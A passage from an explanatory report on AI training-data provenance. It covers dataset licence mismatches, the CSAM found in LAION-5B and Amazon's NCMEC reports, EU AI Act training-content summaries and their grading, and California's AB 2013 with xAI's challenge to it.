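A dataset's licence can also contradict the terms of the sites its data came from. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and compared their licences with their sources' terms. Only 25% of datasets had non-commercial licences, but over 80% of the content came from sources with restrictions that the datasets did not document. This contrast overstates the problem somewhat, because the first figure is a share of datasets and the second is a share of tokens or hours, so a few very large datasets can dominate the second. The paper also reports a more direct measure,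 which is that licence and source terms were inconsistent for over 55% of the content. Whether all these terms are legally enforceable is unsettled.

A developer could copy every dataset's licence label into its disclosure in good faith and still misstate the licences of much of its data, because the labels themselves can be wrong. Readers can check the labels only if the developer names the datasets instead of describing them just as "licensed and public datasets".

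### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the larger LAION set behind Stable Diffusion, lists about 5.8 billion image links with captions. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared hashes of its images with hashes of known abuse images. Some were perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. He also used classifiers and looked for images that closely resembled the matches. The researchers did not view the images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

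404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. A random sample would have needed about 17 million links to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,008. The team reported the addresses to child-protection organisations, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* described the removal of the source material as in progress.

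LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version of 5.5 billion links in August 2024. To clean it, LAION matched its stored hashes against about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, plus Thiel's own, and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). LAION calls this figure an upper bound on the links to known abuse material, since many of the links were probably dead. The total number of abuse images in the dataset could be higher, because matching finds only images already on a list.

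People with older copies of LAION-5B could clean them by deleting every link missing from the new version. The new version also leaves out tens of millions of harmless links, so comparing the two doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images. Outsiders could check whether a developer had cleaned its copy only if the developer disclosed that it used LAION-5B, and which version.

Publishing the index also did harm, because anyone who downloaded it had links to illegal images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who downloaded the full dataset would certainly have such images unless they took extraordinary measures.

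### Amazon's reports without sources

In the second case, Amazon found the suspected images itself, and outsiders could not see the data. US companies must report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. According to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Amazon submitted hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 about material in data it had gathered for AI training. It removed the material before training but told NCMEC almost nothing about where the material came from.

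Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, said the centre could not trace the origin of the images or work to have them taken off the internet. The missing details also limited police looking for offenders and for children in danger. McNulty said other companies had reported far fewer images from their AI work but had included details that police could use.

NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box that covered both images found in training data and images made by a model. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the press and politicians took the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash.

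Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in April that human reviewers had judged 99.60% of its 1,098,047 reports to be false positives and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. It retracted the false positives and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images "where available", but did not say how many had one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists later improvements that NCMEC described in August 2026, including source addresses, file names and the files themselves.

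In January, Amazon said it did not have the data for a usable report "because of how this data is sourced". By April it had found at least some of the addresses. An earlier release, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, quotes NCMEC's account that an Amazon representative described the company's systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information about the underlying content". If that account is accurate, the provenance was missing largely because Amazon designed its systems not to keep it.

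Amazon screened its data before training, while LAION's filters missed links to abuse images, which reached every user. But outsiders could count the abuse images linked in LAION-5B, report their web addresses and remove the links from their own copies. They couldn't learn that nearly all of Amazon's alarms were false until the company told them.

### Synthetic data

The provenance of a synthetic document, which has no original web page, consists of the model that wrote it, the prompts, any text the model was asked to rework, and the model's own training data. This training data is often secret, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on provenance, warns that using data from a system with undisclosed sources may introduce new problems.

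If a developer has a model rephrase a web page, it can store the page's address with the new text, but it has no address to store for anything the model adds from memory. A rephrased page about a lighthouse, for example, might include a sentence from a newspaper that the developer could truthfully say it never crawled.

Synthetic datasets often have poor records of which model generated them. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common generating model listed for public synthetic datasets was ChatGPT with no version given, at 15.0%, ahead of GPT-4 at 14.4%. ChatGPT has run on many models, so this entry doesn't show which one was used. The exact model matters to testers because they may want to check it for traits that subliminal learning could pass on.

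Knowing where the data came from also matters for licences, since some companies restrict what others may do with their models' output. Mahari and colleagues give the example of the model WizardCoder, whose makers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI output with terms that prohibited this.

Researchers are trying to detect such training from the finished model. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) looks for statistical traces that a dataset leaves in a model fine-tuned on it. Its experiments include text generated by commercial models and test whether a developer could evade the audit by paraphrasing the data. The researchers acknowledge that the same technique can expose personal information in the training data.

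Even a reliable detector might show that a model learned from text like ChatGPT's, but it would not show which prompts produced the text or whether the developer generated it deliberately. An ordinary web crawl could also have collected such text, because many web pages now contain chatbot output.

### Which level answers which question

| Question | Disclosure needed |
|---|---|
| Which public datasets did the developer use? | 1a, with names and versions |
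| Who collected or sold the data, and on what terms? | 1b |
| Which model wrote the synthetic data? | 1b, with the version and prompts |
| Is a particular book or picture in the corpus? | 2a |
| Where did the developer get a particular document? | 2a or 2c, with each document's record attached |
| Has the developer left out a source? | 2c, with records from before filtering |

Outsiders with full access to the text still cannot answer the fifth question if the developer has removed the addresses. A membership query that returned the stored record along with "yes" would be more useful to a photographer or the police than terabytes of text without such records. It would also reveal much less of the corpus.

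Outsiders can rarely check supply-chain descriptions (level 1b), so Shen and colleagues expect that challenges may have to come from data vendors, workers or consumers who know a statement is false. Naming the vendors would make such challenges more likely, because a vendor can't dispute a statement that doesn't mention it.

### Whether a large crawl can be traced

Developers reply that nobody can fully trace data on this scale, particularly data that others collected. Amazon, for instance, said it lacked details "because of the third-party nature of the scanned data", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

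Existing datasets show that developers can keep web addresses for large collections of training data. LAION-5B has a link for each of its billions of images, and FineWeb keeps its pages' addresses, which let Li and colleagues search it for state media. Keeping these records should add little to storage. At 200 bytes each, records for all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's main mix would fill about 0.8 terabytes, compared with roughly 24 terabytes for the text itself at four bytes a token.

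Licences are harder to establish. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, or about 2 trillion tokens by the same rule of thumb. For its task datasets, the team used the Data Provenance Initiative's tools to keep only those with an audited open licence and recognised public-domain sources. A large corpus can therefore have documented licences, but the team had to choose sources whose terms it could determine. This excludes most of the web, and the corpus is perhaps a fifth the size of the one Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5.

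An ordinary crawl has no such selection. The CommonPool audit looked for restrictions in image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks, and each method found a largely different set of restricted images. A developer that honoured only one kind of signal would miss most of the images found through the others. None of these signals shows when a site has copied a picture without permission.

The developers are therefore right that they can't establish who owns every document in a crawl, but they should still record where and when they got each one. Owners can often supply that information themselves. The photographer already knows who took the lighthouse picture, so the developer only needs to disclose that it has a copy and which page the copy came from.

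## The European Union's public summaries

European lawmakers wrote the EU's disclosure rule chiefly for copyright owners such as that photographer. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it trained on. The company must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to Recital 107, which explains the article, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with "legitimate interests" enforce their rights, and should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed".

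The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists five groups of interests that the summary should serve: intellectual property, data protection and consumer rights, the diversity of the data, scientific research, and fair competition. Research includes studying "potential risks and harms", so risk assessment is a recognised use. But the template has no field for leaked test questions or dangerous knowledge.

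The rule has applied to new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025. Developers must publish a summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine developers that break the rule up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

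### What the template asks for

The Commission published the template nine days before the rule took effect. The first part identifies the developer, the model, its release date and any earlier model it modifies. The developer then ticks one of three size bands for each type of data:

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
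| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

The largest corpus in the middle text band could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The developer must also give the latest date of data collection and describe the languages covered. It describes regional or demographic features only where that information is "readily available", and it doesn't have to disclose how much each source contributed.

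The second part covers the sources, and the detail required depends on the kind of source:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and of which types |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
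| The developer's own web crawling | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and a list of domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of generating models that are on the market, and information about any others |
| Anything else, such as data from paid workers | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of all public data of one type, measured after filtering. At most 33 text datasets can exceed that threshold, so the list stays short. The threshold also excludes the small datasets that can influence a model most. A developer whose midtraining data made up as small a share as Olmo 3's could describe all of it in one sentence without naming any dataset.

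In the third part, the developer explains how it respected website owners' opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content. The Commission excludes "data selection practices" from the answer about illegal content, giving the example of selecting data to increase a model's capability.

### Which web domains to list

The list of domains is the most specific disclosure the template requires, but the requirement can be read in more than one way. Developers must list the "top 10 %" of domains, as "determined by the size of the content scraped". The natural reading is to rank the domains by size and list the first tenth, which would mean about 1.6 million names for a crawl with as many domains as C4. A developer might instead list the largest domains until they add up to 10% of the content. That list would be far shorter, because the biggest sites hold much more text than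 the average one.

The unit is also unclear. The template defines a domain as the "top and second-level" name, such as example.com, so thousands of separate blogs on one hosting service become a single entry. Taken literally, the definition would also reduce every site ending in .co.uk to "co.uk". Developers must make the list representative across text, images, audio and video, but they have no instructions for weighing an hour of video against a page of text.

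Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Any such company that crawled more than 20,000 domains can therefore stop at 1,000. For a crawl the size of C4, that is about one domain in 16,000.

The list also covers only sites that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there would give the dataset's name and a link but list no domains. Outsiders could look up the domains only if they knew which Common Crawl snapshots the developer used.

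The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain that isn't on the list. This would let rights holders make membership queries for whole websites, but answering is voluntary. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

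### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 metrics, such as whether the developer gave its contact details. An assessor scores each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives more weight to the important ones. Metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which reflects whether people could use the information to protect their rights. Each score becomes a grade from A+ to F.

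In January 2026 the team found only five documents to grade, one of which was a Microsoft "data summary" that did not mention the AI Act. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers still had not published any summaries by March.

Most of the large companies waited until enforcement was close. The AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. Twelve of the 16 ungraded summaries were Microsoft's, and several of those cover old models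 whose summaries are not due until 2027.

The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one, up from 20 in August. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some of the models may not need their own summary. For instance, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the rule may allow if Sol is a version of Luna.

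| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 11 received a B+ or better for usefulness and 27 received a D+ or worse. All 17 summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+.

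The assessors worked from what developers had published and graded the summaries, not the training data, so a false but complete summary could score well. A second assessor checked the first one's scores instead of grading independently, and the team acknowledges that rights holders and other users had not yet tested the method. The assessors also treated optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more. This means a developer can lose marks for omitting something the law doesn't require, so a C doesn't prove a violation.

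The grades also favour models with simple training data, because a section that doesn't apply to a model doesn't count towards its score. Bria AI scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires almost no detail. Pleias, a French company, has an even easier task. According to Pleias' *SYNTH*, the company's two top-graded models are small and were trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens of a single public synthetic dataset. OpenAI has to describe a text corpus at least 50 times as large, from many more kinds of source. This explains some of the difference in grades, but Apertus 1.5 also has a very large corpus, and its summary is far more specific than OpenAI's.

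### Two summaries side by side

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers version 1.5 of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a leading commercial model. The two documents are about the same length.

| | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
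| Latest data | 28 April 2026, for pretraining | 6 August 2026 |
| Large public datasets | 18, with links | "Common Crawl", with no version |
| Crawled domains | None listed | Categories such as "legal and government resources" |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | None named | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others |
| Removal of illegal content | A described classifier, with a link to its training data | A list of methods that OpenAI "may" use |

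**Contamination.** The institute links to a full list of Apertus's pretraining datasets, which an outsider could download and search for test questions. But the summary names no post-training datasets, and Olmo 3's ZebraLogic leak happened in post-training. For GPT-6 Astra, an outsider has only the collection date, which rules out leaks from tests written after 6 August 2026. The date may not hold for later releases, because OpenAI applies the summary's account of the types and quantities of data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and those could include newer data. Neither developer mentions removing test questions.

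**Bias.** The institute reports data in more than 1,000 languages, in proportion to how common each is on the web. Li and colleagues counted state media pages in its largest multilingual source, so an outsider could repeat that count and then estimate the effect of the institute's own filters. An outsider could also test whether the institute's toxicity classifier removes some dialects more than others, as C4's word list did. OpenAI reports "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of other EU languages but gives no figures. It also says the corpus "aims to provide" broad geographic coverage, without saying whether it does.

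Neither summary reveals whether the developer filtered out material that could give a model dangerous capabilities, such as virology papers or hacking instructions. On filtering, the template covers only illegal content, and virology papers are legal. An outsider could search the Apertus datasets for such papers, but can only guess about OpenAI's. OpenAI's summary is more useful on synthetic data because it names three models that generated some of the training data, so a tester could check them for traits they might have passed on. The institute ticks "yes" for synthetic data but names no model in the version that the AI Accountability Lab has archived.

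**Provenance.** The institute gives a licence for each large dataset, which is detailed enough for a reader to find problems. It says it excluded data under "sharealike" terms, which require anyone who adapts a work to share the result on the same terms, yet it lists one speech dataset as partly under such a licence. It may have used only the rest of that dataset, as it did with two others, but it doesn't say so. It also lists an MIT licence for a set of LAION images, but a licence on a dataset of image links doesn't determine who owns the images. Finally, it ticks "yes" for having crawled websites itself but doesn't name a crawler or a site.

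OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it, but doesn't name its data partners. The template has yes and no boxes for whether the developer has licensing deals with rights holders, and OpenAI added a third, "Other". OpenAI says it used public image, audio and video datasets, but the only large dataset it names is text from Common Crawl. If no public image dataset exceeded the 3% threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them. That is possible, but OpenAI may instead have left out a dataset name that the template requires.

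For all four questions, most of what an outsider can learn about Apertus comes from the data its summary links to, which anyone can download, rather than from the summary's description. OpenAI's summary links to no comparable data, so readers have to rely on its wording.

### Gaps that recur

OpenAI's omissions are typical. The AI Accountability Lab reported in August that most developers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, and that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Mistral had not named its crawler. xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content.

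Conditional wording is another common problem. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected" up to a certain date. Such statements are almost impossible to disprove, because a company that says it "may" filter its data is telling the truth whether or not it does.

Several developers also use one summary for many models. The Commission allows this if the summaries would be identical, but Google covers whole families with one document even though it says it trained the models in significantly different ways. Readers can't tell which data went into which model. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries within a family, and these often show real differences. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) both contain OpenAI's clause about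 subsequent releases. The first version of the GPT-5.2 summary is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. OpenAI had released the model by February, so the summary was at least five months late.

The summaries are also hard to find. The lab found several by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host all of them on one site.

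Developers' voluntary disclosures provide a baseline for judging what the law has added. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what developers make public about their models. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that training data was among the most opaque subjects in the index's December 2025 edition, particularly how companies acquire the data and the data's characteristics. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes the training data sections that OpenAI and Google published with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 as very brief and far short of the template.

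The summaries improve on that baseline. OpenAI now discloses size bands, a crawler name, collection dates and some of the models that generated its synthetic data. But disclosure is still weakest in the areas that the index found most opaque, since readers learn little about what OpenAI got from its partners or which websites supplied its text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these included companies that had not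 published a summary and companies that had not answered informal questions about copyright. The AI Office sent separate requests to some developers of the most advanced models, asking about security, monitoring, and how much access they give outside evaluators.

A company that ignores a request receives a second one and can then be fined for not replying. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or order specific changes. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could do more for accuracy than its own checks, since insiders are best placed to recognise a false summary.

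Companies have said little in public. In January, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In August, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none answered immediately. Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with the four developers that had clearly published a summary by January. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote their paper. It accepted the faults they found and said it would take them into account in its next summary.

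By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In early December the AI Office was still investigating whether summaries comply, according to the AI Accountability Lab.

### How much detail to require

AI companies have long argued that their training data is a trade secret. XM's *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*, which predates the template, quotes one person in the industry: "It would be a dream come true to see my competitors' datasets". The Commission accepted part of this argument. It asks for the least detail about licensed data, reasoning that the rights holders signed the contracts and already know about them, and it lets developers keep their data mix and curation methods secret.

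Open Future, a campaign group that had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on what a meaningful template should include, argued that the final template might not deliver the accountability it promised. The exemption for licensed data makes the summaries less useful for assessing risk. An evaluator trying to find out where a model learned chemistry would not know that a publisher had sold the developer an archive of chemistry journals.

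The trade-secret argument is strongest for the data mix, because a competitor could skip many experiments by copying choices such as how often to repeat the best pages. A list of domains would reveal similar but less precise information by showing which sites a company's crawler favoured. The argument is very weak for Common Crawl versions. Every competitor already has these public snapshots, so naming the ones used would reveal little more than dates. It would also let outsiders search the same pages.

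Fear of lawsuits may better explain some of the silence. Orr notes that copyright litigation gives developers a reason to be vague, and the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU may inadvertently create legal exposure for companies that disclose their sources. A list of websites could be very useful to a newspaper's lawyers even if it were worthless to a competitor. But the rule's stated purpose is to help rights holders enforce their rights, so fear of their claims is a poor reason for the AI Office to accept an incomplete list.

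Orr is also doubtful about demands for more detail in the current form. A longer list of contents would show what data a developer used, but not why it chose that data or how its crawler selected pages. These omissions matter most for bias, where the developer's reasons can help outsiders decide what to challenge. They matter less for contamination and provenance, because whether a test question is in the corpus doesn't depend on the developer's reasons.

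Full compliance with the current template would still leave large gaps. If OpenAI listed its domains and crawl versions, outsiders could trace much more of its web text, but they would not learn which benchmarks it had searched for in its training data or whether it had filtered out text about dangerous biology. The Commission can revise the template in light of experience, and it could ask developers to name the benchmarks they searched for and the subjects they tried to remove. Developers could answer both questions without revealing the proportions of their training data mix.

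## California's disclosure law and its court challenge

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law fits on a single page and took effect seven months before the EU could fine anyone for a missing summary. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it, and the case may help settle how much detail an American state can demand.

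### What AB 2013 requires

*Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law) covers any generative AI system released on or after 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid. The developer must post the documentation on its website before release and before each "substantial modification". The newsletter Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that this means an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, including by retraining or fine-tuning.

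The documentation must include "a high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses at least twelve topics. The law doesn't say how detailed the summary has to be. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range, and can estimate it for datasets that keep changing. The law doesn't define "data point", so Olmo 3's main mix could count as 3.87 billion data points, counting documents, or 5.93 trillion, counting tokens.

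Six of the topics are mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. Almost any developer that trains on a large web crawl would have to answer yes to both, so outsiders learn very little from the answers. The answers would be more useful if developers gave them separately for each dataset, but the law doesn't clearly require that.

As written, California's law goes further than the EU's template on two topics. Developers must give the "sources or owners" of their datasets, with no exception for licensed data, while the EU lets them keep their licensing partners' names private. They must also say whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why. For example, a developer could disclose that it removed virology papers to make its model less useful for building weapons.

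The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or flying aircraft in the national airspace. It also exempts defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies. It does not exempt small companies or open-weight models.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, at the Attorney General's discretion. When the institute wrote, the Attorney General had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Until the state acts, developers decide for themselves how much detail is enough.

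### How the bill lost detail

The bill became broader and vaguer as it passed through the legislature in 2024. Early revisions added personal information, changes to the datasets and statistics about them to the required disclosures. Opponents then objected that the bill was technically infeasible, defined its terms poorly and did too little to protect trade secrets. In response, committees weakened the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary", according to Shen and colleagues. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an analysis of the June version, already uses the weaker phrase. Later amendments allowed ranges instead of exact numbers and added exemptions.

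A "description" could also have been short, but the state could probably have argued more easily that a few general sentences didn't qualify as one.

The Senate also limited the bill to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers, but software that only scores job applicants may not count as generative. Lobbyists also complained that the phrase "but not limited to" was too open-ended. The legislature kept the phrase, and xAI now makes the same complaint in court.

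### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long, shorter than the section of the law that requires it, and covers all of the company's systems at once.

| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, third-party partners, users, human trainers and researchers; none named |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps systems "better understand human language and the world" |
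| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain |
| Bought or licensed | Some data comes through partnerships with third parties |
| Personal information | Some data "may include" it |
| Aggregate consumer information (about groups, with identities removed) | Some data "may include" it |
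| Cleaning and its purpose | Various techniques to improve performance and accuracy, and steps to reduce personal information |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| First use in development | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI's summary addresses every topic, but few of its answers would distinguish the company from a competitor. One of the few specific facts, a 2021 start date for using training data, is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and must have trained it before then. The date may refer only to systems that the law covers, but the summary doesn't explain this.

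Google also published one brief statement for many products, from Search and YouTube to Gemini, so a reader can't tell which disclosure applies to which product. In a passage quoted by Shen and colleagues, Google acknowledges that some datasets include personal information, which is more definite than OpenAI's "may include". Google says only that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material.

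xAI published its disclosure on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, and described it as a high-level account that reveals no trade secrets. Popular AI reports that it names broad groups of sources, including public internet data and third-party material.

Anthropic's disclosure has had mixed reviews. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic filings as broad and generalised, with little detail about particular datasets. But Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's the most detailed of the three they compared, ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. It attempts to cover all the topics and gives some information about how the company acquires and processes data. Both judgements can be right, because the other two disclosures give so little detail. Shen and colleagues also conclude that none of the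 three is specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright.

These first attempts may become the norm. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says many developers appeared to be waiting for the largest companies to publish their disclosures, and will probably model their own on them.

### Little help with the four questions

None of the twelve topics covers contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a collection date, which at least rules out leaks from tests created after that date. In its California summary, OpenAI gives one answer for the whole company and says collection is continuing, so the summary doesn't rule out leaks from any test for any model.

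Bias is also hard to assess from OpenAI's summary, which has no information on the languages, regions or groups of people in the data. The law doesn't expressly require developers to disclose these details.

**Dangerous capabilities.** The question about data cleaning is the most promising part of the law for assessing this risk, but OpenAI's answer mentions only performance, accuracy and personal information. OpenAI's summary omits the biosecurity filtering it had already announced for gpt-oss, although it refers readers to the system cards for more information.

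OpenAI discloses that it uses synthetic data and data from partners, but not which models generated the synthetic data or who the partners are. Popular AI suggests that a California summary might give an illustrator a dataset source and a collection period to check. For OpenAI, the source would be "publicly available data" and the period would be everything since about 2018. Anthropic's account of how it acquires data is probably more useful, but it still can't show whether a particular drawing is in the training data.

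### xAI's three claims

xAI asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win on at least one of three claims.

xAI first argues that the law takes its property by forcing it to publish trade secrets, which would destroy them. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the complaint describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for some facts. If a company found that an obscure archive greatly improved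 its model, a competitor who learned the archive's name could approach its owner too.

Judge Bernal found xAI's description of its trade secrets too abstract. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and never alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but a company has to identify a secret clearly enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

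The other companies' behaviour also weakens this claim. According to the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance suggests that a developer can satisfy the law without revealing sensitive details. xAI itself had published a summary under the EU's template by August 2026, so nothing in that summary can still be a secret in California.

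xAI's second claim is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies:

| Test | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
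| The test for factual disclosures (*Zauderer*, 1985) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome |

Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they tell people about a product they might use. That ruled out strict scrutiny. He leaned toward the third test but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising, so he chose intermediate scrutiny.

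The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about the datasets. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he added that xAI might later prove "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries", or show that the law demands more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, of winning on this claim.

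The third claim is that the law is too vague to follow, because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics isn't exhaustive. Bernal replied that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty. He thought "high-level summary" was unclear on its own, but he thought the list of topics made it clear enough. He did not decide whether "training" data and "development" data mean the same thing in the law.

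xAI did win on one preliminary point. California argued that the company had no right to sue because it faced no real threat of enforcement. The judge disagreed, partly because the state wouldn't promise to leave xAI alone. California has therefore told the courts that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, without ruling out action against a company that has published one.

### The appeal

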